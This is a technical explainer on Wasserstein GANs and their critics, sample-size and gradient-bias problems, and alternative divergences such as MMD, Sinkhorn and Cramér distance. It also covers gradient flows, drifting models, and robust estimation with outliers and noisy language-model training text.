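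The experiments in "Wasserstein GAN" also showed no mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of picture. The paper argues that a fully trained critic makes collapse impossible, because collapse happens when the generator moves its samples toward the point that a fixed critic scores highest.

Wasserstein GAN cautions that losses from different critics are not comparable, because the constant K depends on the critic's architecture, and that a critic of limited size leaves an unknown gap between the estimate and the true distance. It also reports that training sometimes became unstable with high learning rates or with Adam, a momentum-based optimiser.

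### The gradient penalty

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on the critic's slope. For a critic D the loss is

E_model[D] − E_data[D] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

where x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and λ is usually 10. The target is 1 because the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the routes that probability travels. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, states that the slope is 1 everywhere, which is too strong, as the gap between 3 and 5 in the example shows. According to the survey, clipping also biases the critic towards overly simple functions.

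On CIFAR-10, the penalty trained faster and scored better than clipping, even with the same optimiser, and Adam improved the result further. The penalty matched a standard convolutional GAN, and although it took longer to do so, its final score was steadier.

The penalty enforces the constraint only loosely. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that it acts only at the sampled points and leaves much of the space unchecked. The penalty can also penalise an optimal critic. When the generator matches the data perfectly, W1 is zero and a constant critic is optimal, but its slope is 0, so it incurs the full penalty λ.

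### How many samples W1 needs

Even a perfect critic would have to estimate the Wasserstein distance from samples. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk et al., 2021) distinguishes the distance between two distributions from the distance between two batches drawn from them. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the difference between these distances shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the batch size n grows, the same slow rate as for estimating a full distribution on a d-dimensional surface. CIFAR-10 images lie on a surface with an estimated dimension of about 20.

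They drew pairs of samples, each of up to 10,000 points, from the same 20-dimensional standard normal, so the true distance was zero, and measured W1 between them. Extending the fitted line, they concluded that an error of 0.1 would need over 10²⁰ samples and an error of 0.01 over 10⁴⁰. These figures extrapolate at least sixteen orders of magnitude beyond the largest sample, so their exact values are unreliable, but they are probably too low. With 10,000 points in each sample, a typical point is still about 3 units from its nearest neighbour in the other sample, and reducing that distance to 0.1 at the rate n^(−1/20) takes more than 10²⁹ times as many points.

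In high dimensions, the error also gives a model that always outputs the mean a smaller batch distance than a perfect model. Two random draws from a d-dimensional standard normal are about √(2d) apart, but each is only about √d from the mean. These distances barely vary when d is large, so a small batch contains no close pairs. Stanczuk and colleagues observed the smaller distance for the mean in their normal example above 15 dimensions.

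They found the same effect in photographs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, a batch that repeated the average face was on average 47.91 from a batch of real faces, and a batch of cluster centres, each a blurry blend of similar faces, was 39.44 away. Both were closer to the real batch than a second batch of real faces was. They also proved that, of all distributions on k points, the one on the cluster centres has the smallest W1 to the data set, where the clustering minimises the total distance from each image to its nearest centre. Training compares random batches rather than the whole data set, and they leave that case open.

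### What the critic measures

Stanczuk and colleagues then tested how accurately a critic with a gradient penalty estimates W1. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the exact distance between them by linear programming, which gave 41.21. Then they trained a critic on batches of 64 for 300,000 updates, compared with the ten or fewer it gets between generator steps in practice. They divided its estimate by the steepest slope they could find, which favours the critic because the true maximum may be steeper. The result was still only about a tenth of the exact distance, across many values of λ, batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

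This test is weaker evidence against the critic if the two sets were random draws from the same collection. In that case, the distance between their sources is zero, the whole 41.21 comes from sampling, and the critic's lower figure is nearer to the distance that matters for training. Stanczuk and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by fitting a mixture of eight normals in two dimensions, where 1,000 samples are enough to estimate W1 accurately. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss.

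Their third test replaced the gradient penalty with the c-transform, which takes any critic values f(y) on the real images and assigns each generated image x the smallest value of ‖x − y‖ − f(y) over the batch. No pair can then violate the constraint, and the estimate of the batch distance becomes very accurate. The faces became blurry and looked much like the cluster centres. The gradient-penalty version produced realistic faces, but its loss didn't track the batch distance or fall as the faces improved. This contradicts the 2017 claim that the loss is meaningful, at least for this version and data set.

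### Biased gradients from small batches

Gradient descent on batches works when the average batch gradient equals the gradient of the true loss. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) used binary data to show that the Wasserstein distance doesn't have this property.

Let the data be 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, and let the model give 1 with probability s. The true distance is |r − s|, which is smallest at s = r. With one observation per batch, the batch distance is s if the observation is 0 and 1 − s if it is 1, so its average is

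(1 − r)s + r(1 − s) = r + (1 − 2r)s

The average batch distance is a straight line in s. For r = 0.6 it falls until s = 1, so descent ends at a model that always produces 1. At s = 0.8 the true slope is +1, so descent on the true distance would move s back towards 0.6, but the average batch slope is −0.2.

Increasing the batch size does not in general remove the bias. The model probability s that minimises the average batch distance is the median share of ones in a batch. If the true probability r is 0.01, a batch of 64 contains no ones 53 per cent of the time, so the median is zero and the model that minimises this distance never produces a 1. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for every batch size, some pair of such distributions has a gradient bias of at least 2e⁻², or 0.27. Maximum likelihood avoids this bias because the log-likelihood is linear in the share of ones, which equals r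 on average.

This does not conflict with the convergence of the minimum Wasserstein estimate, which uses the distance to the whole sample at once. The problem comes from averaging the distances to many small batches. Bellemare and colleagues also trained a network to predict a song's year, from 1922 to 2011, and the batch Wasserstein loss gave clearly worse predictions than the alternatives.

They conjecture that the bias also affects Wasserstein GANs at a fixed batch size, though it should be weaker there. The critic keeps its weights between batches instead of solving each batch's transport problem from scratch, and the generator's gradient is unbiased for a given critic, so the error is in the critic. The c-transform does solve each batch's problem, so it has the full bias.

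### Why Wasserstein GANs worked

If the critic doesn't measure W1, and estimating W1 more accurately makes the images worse, something else must explain the good results. Stanczuk and colleagues think it is the limit on the critic's slope. They trained a Wasserstein GAN and an original GAN on the eight-normal mixture, each with and without a critic that is 1-Lipschitz by construction. The constraint improved both, although the original GAN's theory, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, doesn't require it.

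Fedus and colleagues found that gradient penalties help regardless of which divergence the GAN is supposed to minimise, and argued that GAN training does not have to lower a divergence at every step. Lucic and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAN on four image data sets, with 100 random settings for each. No loss was consistently best, and with the right settings the original GAN came close to or matched the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty.

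A calculation on the parallel segments supports the slope explanation. A slope limit made the adversarial bound for forward KL grow with the distance θ between the segments, and it has a similar effect on the original GAN's objective V, which is otherwise flat. If the score inside the discriminator's sigmoid cannot have a slope above 1, the best scores are θ/2 on the data and −θ/2 on the model, and V has slope 1/(1 + e^(θ/2)) in θ. This slope is 0.38 at θ = 1 and 0.007 at θ = 10. Unlike the gradient of W1, the gradient of V fades with distance, but it always directs the model toward the data.

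The 2017 account was right that a GAN needs an objective that varies with distance when supports don't overlap. A slope limit is enough to provide this, whether or not the rest of the objective is W1. But the account was wrong to claim that training minimises W1 between images.

W1 did even worse in a more recent comparison. Caucheteux, Bonet and Korba (2026), in *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows*, trained GANs for several objectives on CIFAR-10, with the same small generator of about a million parameters and a gradient penalty on every critic. The FID scores, averaged over three runs, were 14.6 for Jensen-Shannon, 15.6 for the χ² (Pearson) divergence, 15.8 for reverse KL and 35.4 for W1. They used similar settings for every objective instead of tuning each one, and Lucic and colleagues' results are a reason not to read too much into such a comparison. Still, W1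 had no visible advantage once every critic had a gradient penalty.

Diffusion models dominate image generation, but Caucheteux and colleagues count a 2024 GAN by Huang and colleagues among the methods that remain highly competitive and generate images faster.

### Substitutes and what they give up

Several other measures are easier to estimate than the Wasserstein distance and are still somewhat sensitive to distance. Two small cases show how they differ. In the first, all the data lie at one point and all the model's probability lies at another, a distance θ away. In the second, both distributions occupy the same two points, a distance L apart, but the model puts a share δ of its probability on the wrong one.

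| Measure | Two points θ apart | Share δ misplaced by L |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | θ | δL |
| Sinkhorn divergence, very small ε | θ | about δL |
| Sinkhorn divergence, very large ε | θ | δ²L |
| Sliced W2, squared, in d dimensions | θ²/d | δL²/d |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width τ | 2 − 2e^(−θ²/τ) | δ²(2 − 2e^(−L²/τ)) |
| Cramér distance, on a line | θ | δ²L |

**Sinkhorn divergences** add a penalty to the transport cost, equal to ε times the KL divergence from the plan to a random pairing of data and model points. The penalty blurs the plan and lets an algorithm find it quickly by rescaling rows and columns in turn. Blurring gives a positive cost even between identical distributions, so the divergence subtracts half the cost of transporting each distribution to itself. As ε grows, the plan approaches random pairing and the divergence approaches E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖, where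 X and X′ are drawn from the data and Y and Y′ from the model, all independently.

A large ε solves the sample-size problem. With ε = 100, Stanczuk and colleagues got a divergence near zero from 500 points in 20 dimensions. But a large ε also loses the transport geometry, since a misplaced mass δ now counts as δ² instead of δ. They also trained image generators on exact batch Sinkhorn divergences with ε from 0.01 to 100, and the faces were blurry and alike at every setting. Neither sample size nor a weak critic can explain this result across all settings, so they attribute it to the straight-line distance between pixels, which all these versions use. The blur at small ε could still come from the sample-size problem.

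**Sliced Wasserstein distances** project both samples onto random directions, compute W2 on each line by sorting, and average the squares. Because each problem is one-dimensional, the estimation error no longer grows rapidly with d. But a random direction captures little of any one difference between the samples. In 784 dimensions, a shift of 28 units gives a sliced distance of 1.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares average similarities, measured by a kernel k such as e^(−‖x−y‖²/τ):

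MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

The MMD's best critic has a closed form, so there is no second network to train, but a kernel must be chosen. With a narrow kernel, the MMD is as flat as the Jensen-Shannon divergence once the points are well apart: at τ = 1 and θ = 10, the squared MMD differs from its maximum of 2 by about 10⁻⁴³. The amount of computation grows with the square of the batch size, and Arjovsky and colleagues estimated that images of 64 by 64 pixels would need batches of at least 4,096. They acknowledged that this theoretical figure is unfair to MMD, since the original experiments used batches of 1,000.

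Caucheteux and colleagues found that minimising the squared MMD directly, with no adversarial critic, worked on two-dimensional data but produced poor digits on MNIST. Applying the kernel to learned features fixed this, but those features come from an adversarially trained network, so the method again needs a critic.

**The Cramér distance** is ∫(F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is the formula for W1 with a square in place of the absolute value. For the yes-or-no data it equals (r − s)². Its average over batches is (r − s)² plus the variance of the batch's share of ones. That variance doesn't depend on s, so the gradient is unbiased. Bellemare and colleagues prove that replacing the square with any other power loses this property. The energy distance, 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖, extends the Cramér distance to several dimensions. It is twice the Sinkhorn divergence at very large ε, and also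 a squared MMD with a kernel based on −‖x − y‖.

In the song-year task, training with the Cramér distance gave the lowest error, even as measured by the batch Wasserstein loss. The paper calls the Cramér distance strictly superior to Wasserstein for machine learning, but the table shows that it penalises some errors much less. Misplacing 1 per cent of the probability by a distance L adds 0.01L to W1 but only 0.0001L to the Cramér distance, so the penalty for dropping a small, distant cluster is very small.

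### Wasserstein gradient flows

Much recent work with "Wasserstein" in its name doesn't minimise a Wasserstein distance at all. A Wasserstein gradient flow lowers some other objective, often a KL divergence, and uses W2 only to measure how far the model moves at each step. In the discrete version, each new model minimises

objective(new model) + W2²(new model, old model)/(2τ)

where τ is now a step size. For reverse KL, tiny steps amount to moving every generated sample x with velocity ∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x), uphill in the data density and away from crowds of other samples. The final target is still the minimum of reverse KL.

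*On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (Gretton, Wenliang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which data and model both sit at two points, −D and D, with different weights. Suppose D = 3, and the data have half their probability on the left while the model has only 0.2 there. A flow that minimises W2² has to send 37.5 per cent of the right-hand samples six units to the left, so their average velocity is −2.25. The KL flow uses densities estimated by blurring the samples with a Gaussian kernel. With a kernel width of 1, the velocity is about −10⁻¹⁵ and the weights stay wrong, because a wrong weight multiplies the density inside a peak by a constant, which leaves the slope of its logarithm unchanged.

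Limiting the step can still help a GAN. Caucheteux and colleagues added the W2 term to their GAN objectives as a penalty on how far each generated image moves from its earlier version. With a suitable τ, the penalty lowered the FID for W1 from 35.4 to 22.7 and for MMD from 49.4 to 15.8, and added roughly 9 per cent to the computing time. The best scores for reverse KL and χ² improved by less than one point, and Jensen-Shannon did not improve. The size of the MMD improvement is uncertain, since MMD without the penalty scored 25.5 in a second set of runs.

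### Drifting models

Drifting models, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2026, turn noise into an image in a single step and need no critic. The training target for each generated sample x is x plus the weighted average of nearby real samples minus the weighted average of nearby generated ones. The generator learns by regression toward this target, which stays fixed during the update. Cao, Wei and Liu (2026), in *Gradient Flow Drifting*, cite FID scores of 1.54 and 1.61 for these models on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the best for one-step generators at the time. Training compares images by learned features, which avoids the pixel-based ground distance that Stanczuk and colleagues blamed for blur.

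With a Gaussian kernel, the simplest version of this drift is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the log densities of the blurred data and model distributions. Cao and colleagues concluded that it is the Wasserstein gradient flow of the KL between the blurred distributions. (They call this KL "forward", but it is KL(model‖data), the reverse KL.) Gretton and colleagues corrected this, because the flow of that objective averages the gradients over the kernel a second time. The simple drift is better understood as the ordinary reverse-KL flow with the blurred densities in place of the original ones.

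Deng and colleagues ran a different algorithm, which normalises the weights over both rows and columns, like one unfinished round of the Sinkhorn algorithm. For a close variant with a Gaussian kernel, Gretton and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the drift vanishes only when model and data agree. They also prove that the drift is generally not the Wasserstein gradient of any objective, so no single quantity is sure to fall during training. In the two-point example, the variant stalls just as the KL flow does.

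Gretton and colleagues compared six drifts, each with its own objective or algorithm: reverse KL, MMD, the converged Sinkhorn divergence, sliced Wasserstein, Deng and colleagues' algorithm and their own variant of it. They trained generators on five two-dimensional data sets, 20 times for each combination, and scored the samples by squared MMD. All six reached about the same best score at some setting. They differed in how much the setting mattered:

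- Reverse KL dropped parts of the data when the kernel was too narrow and lost fine detail when it was too wide.
- The converged Sinkhorn divergence tolerated very small ε and got worse only when ε was large.
- The variant coped better with small values than Deng and colleagues' original.
- For sliced Wasserstein, anything from 1 to 100 directions gave the same quality.

The tie for first place may not carry over to images, because sample size and ground distance caused the most trouble on faces, and neither is a problem with two-dimensional data. The sensitivity to kernel width is more likely to carry over, because the exponential factor that froze the weights in the two-point example shrinks as the peaks move apart.

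## Outliers and contaminated data

The earlier examples took the data to be a fair sample of whatever the model was supposed to describe. Real data sets also contain misread instruments, wrong labels and text scraped from the wrong page. Contamination is the case in which a fraction ε of the data comes from some other source. In the standard version, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the observations follow the mixture

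(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution we want and Q can be anything. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier (2019), in *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation*, also treat a harsher, adversarial version, in which up to a fraction ε of the observations can take any values at all.

### One observation at 1,000

Suppose 99 observations come from N(0, 1) and one is at 1,000, perhaps because someone lost a decimal point. If the model is N(μ, 1), maximum likelihood sets μ to the sample average, which is about 10 and far from every observation. Minimizing W2 gives the same answer, because its location estimate is also the sample average.

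W1 puts the centre within ordinary sampling error of 0. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* explains why. On a line, W1 pairs the sorted observations with sorted draws from the model and minimises the sum of absolute differences, which makes the fit a median regression. With the width fixed, μ is the median of the paired differences. The outlier contributes one difference of about 997, and increasing it to 5 million would not change the median. If the width is also fitted, maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of about 99.5, while W1 gives about 1.01.

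Statisticians describe this sensitivity with the influence function, which *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) reviews. It is the shift in an estimate when a tiny fraction of the data moves to a point z, divided by that fraction. For the mean it equals z minus the mean, so it is unbounded. For the median of a standard normal its magnitude never exceeds 1.25, so 1 per cent contamination moves the median by at most about 0.013. A second measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of observations whose replacement can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. This is one observation for the mean and half of them for the median.

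### A stable fit with an unstable distance

The W1 distance between the sample and the fitted normal is about 10, because 1 per cent of the probability has to move almost 1,000 units. Moving the outlier to a million raises the distance to about 10,000, although the fitted centre does not move. Anyone who uses the distance itself, for example to test whether a model fits, gets a number that mostly reflects one bad point. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) starts from the problem that the distance grows without bound as the outlier moves away, however small the contaminated fraction ε is.

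*Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) reports that the W1 distance between clean and contaminated samples rose steadily as contamination increased from 1 to 4 per cent, but that the limit on the critic's slope also limits how much gradient any one point can contribute. A distance that can handle disjoint supports is therefore not necessarily robust to outliers, because it also depends on how far away they are.

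The ranking reverses when the error instead moves every observation slightly. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) studies this case, called Wasserstein contamination. For example, rounding every measurement leaves the data close to the original distribution in W1 but at a total variation distance of 1 from it, as with the earlier model that produced only a thousand values.

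### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Moving a fraction ε of the probability changes total variation by at most ε, wherever the probability goes. In the example, the total variation from the contaminated distribution is 0.01 for the model centred on 0 and almost exactly 1 for the model centred on 10. If the family contains P, the best fit to the contaminated distribution is within ε of it, and the contaminated distribution is within ε of P, so the fit is within 2ε of P. Here 2ε is 0.02, which for normals of width 1 puts the fitted centre at most 0.05 from the true one. Because the outlier in this example is so distant, the best centre is 0.

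The squared Hellinger distance, 1 − ∫√(pq) dx, also lies between 0 and 1. For the contaminated data it is 1 − √0.99 × e^(−μ²/8), which is smallest at μ = 0.

Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier borrow an example from Birgé in which maximum likelihood does much worse. Each of n observations is uniform on [0, 0.1] with probability 1 − 2/n and otherwise uniform on [0.1, 0.9], so the sample contains two outliers on average, whatever its size. The model is uniform on [0, θ], and it fits well at θ = 0.1, where its squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution is below 5/(4n). But maximum likelihood sets θ to the largest observation, which is usually an outlier, and its expected squared Hellinger distance stays above 0.38 however large n is.

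Bounded divergences have two drawbacks. If the search starts at μ = 500, the total variation is flat, so its gradient does not move the centre towards 0. If the outlier were a small cluster of width 1, the total variation would also have a local minimum at 1,000. This is hard to avoid, because an objective that ignores distance for outliers also ignores it for real data the model has not yet reached.

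The other drawback is that estimation is difficult. A raw sample is at total variation distance 1 from every continuous model, so the statistician has to estimate a density first or compare probabilities only on selected sets. Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier point out that the total variation estimators of Yatracos and of Devroye and Lugosi have strong guarantees but are computationally intractable. The same is true of the later ρ-estimators, which are robust in Hellinger distance.

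### Density power divergence

Basu and colleagues proposed a practical compromise in 1998. For data density g, model density f and a constant α > 0, the density power divergence is

d_α(g, f) = ∫ [f^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) g f^α + (1/α) g^(1+α)] dx

The density power divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and equals the integrated squared difference between the densities at α = 1. It can be minimized without estimating the data density, because the term containing only that density does not depend on the model, and the cross term needs only the average of f^α over the observations, where f is the model density.

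For the normal with known width, minimising this divergence means maximising the sum of e^(−α(xᵢ−μ)²/2). The solution is an average of the observations weighted by e^(−α(xᵢ−μ)²/2). At α = 0 all the weights are 1 and the result is the sample average. At α = 0.5 the observation at 1,000 has a weight of about e^(−250,000).

The table gives the shift in the fitted centre when 1 per cent of a large sample sits at one point.

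| Estimate | Outliers at 1.4 | At 3 | At 10 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood and W2 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 10 |
| W1 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Outliers at a distance of 1/√α, or 1.41 here, affect the density power estimate most, and they are indistinguishable from ordinary data. The estimate is also less precise than maximum likelihood when the data are clean, with a variance 1 per cent higher at α = 0.1, 19 per cent higher at α = 0.5 and 54 per cent higher at α = 1. *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* (2025) describes the same trade-off between robustness and precision for heavy-tailed data.

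*Robust and efficient estimation for the Generalized Extreme-Value distribution* (2025) applies the method to floods in the UK, using the model that climate scientists fit to yearly maximum temperatures. Some caution seems right, because the method can give a low weight to a real record flood as well as to a misread gauge, and the record flood may be the most important observation in the series.

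*Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) proves that one estimator of location has a breakdown point of one half in any dimension. In simulations with a contaminating cluster 100 units away, its error never approached 100 for any share of contamination up to one half. Below the breakdown point, the error is bounded but can still be large.

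### Estimation with MMD

Minimum-MMD estimation chooses the parameters that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the model and the sample. For the normal with known width and the kernel e^(−(x−y)²/γ²), this means maximising the sum of e^(−(xᵢ−μ)²/(γ²+2)). This is the density power estimate with α = 2/(γ² + 2), so the table's last row also describes MMD with γ = √2. Unlike the density power estimate, MMD needs only samples from the model, so it also works for simulators whose density has no known formula.

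With independent observations and a kernel that never exceeds 1, Chérief-Abdellatif and Alquier prove that the expected MMD between the fitted model and P is at most

4ε + 2/√n

They assume nothing about Q. The second term doubles in the adversarial version. Contamination matters little until ε exceeds roughly 1/√n, so a sample of 10,000 can contain about 100 outliers without slowing the rate of convergence.

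The guarantee weakens in high dimensions. Points from a d-dimensional standard normal lie about √d from the centre, so an outlier at that distance is no farther out than a typical point. With a kernel width suited to that scale, a fraction ε of outliers at one such point moves the fitted centre by about ε√d. For d = 784 and ε = 0.01 the shift is 0.28, the same as for the sample average. Much more distant outliers have almost no effect. The best possible estimators avoid the factor √d. Tukey's median is one of them, but it takes too long to compute. Since 2016 researchers have found fast algorithms that nearly match its accuracy.

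*Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) adapts MMD estimation to incomplete data, and *Generalising maximum mean discrepancy* (2026) gives a wider family of kernel divergences whose error also grows only in proportion to ε.

### Flexible models copy the contamination

All these fits ignore the point at 1,000 partly because N(μ, 1) cannot put a small peak there. Suppose the model gains a second peak with a free weight. Placing that peak at 1,000 with 1 per cent of the probability reduces W1 from about 10 to nearly 0 and total variation from 0.01 to 0. The reduction in total variation is much smaller, but no increase elsewhere offsets it. Once the family contains the contaminated distribution, that distribution minimises any divergence that is zero only when model and data agree.

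Image generators and large language models are closer to this flexible case than to the single normal. Gligić and Farahi (2026) point out in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* that MMD applied directly to a contaminated pool can lead to the wrong distribution, even with very large samples. For a flexible model, the choice of divergence matters only if the objective is designed to discard some probability or someone supplies information about which points are bad.

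Gligić and Farahi use two sources of information about which observations belong to the clean distribution. Every observation has a rough score, and experts check a small random subset. Suppose 10,000 observations all score 0.9 but only 7,000 belong. The scores add up to 9,000, which is 2,000 too many. In a check of 100 observations, the scores exceed the true labels (1 if an observation belongs, 0 if not) by 0.2 on average, or 20 in total. Each checked observation represents 100, so the correction subtracts 2,000 and gives the right count. Applying the same correction to the sums of kernel values in MMD gives the right sums on average, however bad the scores are. A generative model trained this way recovered the clean distribution from a heavily contaminated pool.

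Flow matching trains a network to carry random noise to data along a velocity field. With the usual squared error, the network learns the mean velocity of all the noise-data pairs that pass through a location, and the resulting model reproduces the contaminated distribution exactly. *Euclidean Distance-based Flow Matching* (Heilmann and Ochs, 2026) replaces the squared error with the unsquared distance, so the network learns the geometric median, the point with the least total distance to all the velocities. The median resists contamination wherever fewer than half of the pairs lead to bad data. On CIFAR-10 images, the method had a clear advantage when contamination was severe.

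But the new objective no longer guarantees the right distribution on clean data. In the two-point example from the discussion of manifold overfitting, the data has probability 0.3 at −1 and 0.7 at 1. The median velocity always moves a sample toward whichever point is more probable given its current position, so only about 10 per cent of the samples reach −1. If the point at −1 holds 1 per cent of the data, about 0.1 per cent of the samples reach it. This is useful when the 1 per cent is an error, but the objective also suppresses rare real data because it cannot distinguish the two.

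### Optimal transport that leaves some mass behind

Ordinary transport plans must account for every observation. Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, relax this rule by letting the plan reweight the data. A budget ρ limits how far the weights w can stray from 1:

½ E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ

Dropping a fraction ε of the data completely requires a budget of ε/(2(1 − ε)), which is about 0.005 in the example. With that budget, the transport plan can ignore the point at 1,000, and Balaji and colleagues prove that the robust distance is no larger than the distance for the clean data.

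An ordinary Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10 photographs mixed with handwritten digits generated both, and its FID score got worse as the share of digits grew. In the robust version, a second network learned the weights and gave the digits low ones, which kept the score roughly constant. The user still has to choose ρ, either from a known share of outliers or by validation.

Nietert and colleagues instead allow the plan to delete up to a fraction ε of each distribution and rescale the rest. In the dual form, this only requires subtracting a penalty from the critic's objective:

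ε × (largest critic value − smallest critic value)

Sloping all the way out to the outlier raises an ordinary critic's objective by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. With ε = 0.01, the penalty for that slope is also about 10, which roughly cancels the gain. A developer can add the penalty to an existing Wasserstein GAN by computing it from the critic's largest and smallest outputs in each batch.

They also show how much error is unavoidable for any method. A clean distribution with a standard deviation of about 1 can hold 1 per cent of its probability at a distance of 10 from the rest, and no method can distinguish this from 1 per cent contamination. The distributions with and without that 1 per cent are 0.1 apart in W1. In general, if the clean distributions have a bounded q-th moment, the unavoidable error in W_p is of the order ε^(1/p − 1/q).

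Later versions differ mainly in how they discard mass. *Robust Wasserstein barycenter* (2026) caps the transport cost. With a cap of 5, the outlier adds at most 0.05 to W1, but real data more than 5 units from the model also give no gradient. *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) reweights the data under a KL penalty before measuring W2. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) selects which samples to keep and traces the theory back to Donoho and Liu's 1988 work on minimum-distance estimates.

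### Noisy training text

False or irrelevant text can contaminate the training data of language models. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, classified 300 headlines from a news summarisation data set and found that 35 per cent contained facts missing from the source text, such as the day of the week. A model trained on such headlines by maximum likelihood learns to invent facts of this kind. The average loss on these headlines was 34.3, against 20.5 for the others.

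Their remedy, loss truncation, first trains on everything and then skips the fraction c of examples with the highest loss. It rests on the inequality

TV(data, model)² ≤ ½ KL(truncated data‖model) + 2c + c²

where TV is total variation. If the model gives zero probability to 1 per cent of the data and fits the rest perfectly, the ordinary KL is infinite, the total variation is 0.01 and the bound is 0.14. The bound is informative only for small c, however. Kang and Hashimoto used c = 0.6 for the headlines, which makes the last two terms 1.56, and total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. It raised a human-judged quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88.

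Whether high loss identifies bad text depends on the data. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that loss differed only slightly between clean and noisy examples, and truncated the loss on individual tokens instead. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that on long stories, truncation removed the longest examples, and the model then wrote stories that were too short.

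Ji and colleagues tried to minimise total variation directly. Since the true probability of a token is unknown, they replace it with a mixture of the observed token and the model's own prediction. The result is the ordinary loss with a weight on each token,

p/(γ + (1 − γ)p)

where p is the model's probability for the observed token. At γ = 0 this is maximum likelihood, and at γ = 1 the weight is p. The replacement changes the optimum. The table gives the best probability for the rarer of two possible tokens, for a fully flexible model and without the lower limit that Ji and colleagues put on the weight to steady early training.

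| Share of the rarer token in the data | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.6% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 43.9% | 0% |

True total variation would be lowest when the model's probabilities match the token frequencies in the data. The substitute drops rare tokens and, at γ = 1, all but the most common token. Ji and colleagues tuned γ for each task. The best value for translation was about 0.1, which raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 34.3 to 35.1. The best value for stories was about 0.00001, so only extremely improbable tokens lost much weight.

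*Error Norm Truncation* (2023) also uses the probabilities of the tokens that did not occur. If the observed token has probability 0.01, its loss is 4.6 whether the model gave 0.99 to a single alternative or spread it over a hundred. The method treats the first case as more likely to be bad data. On translation data, dropping the sentences with the highest error by this measure worked better than dropping the same share with the highest loss, at every share tested.

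Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a later method for fine-tuning language models, also uses a weight equal to p, which is the γ = 1 case (*PriFT*, 2026, gives the formula). *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that this training ends with all the probability on the most common token, as in the table's last column. Several successors soften the effect. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) lists one that raises p to a power set by the typical loss in the batch, and another that gives less weight to positions where the model is already certain. *PriFT* describes a third, which adds a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Putting all the probability on one token may do little harm in a mathematics answer with one correct next step, but a model that should write varied text loses legitimate alternatives along with the noise.
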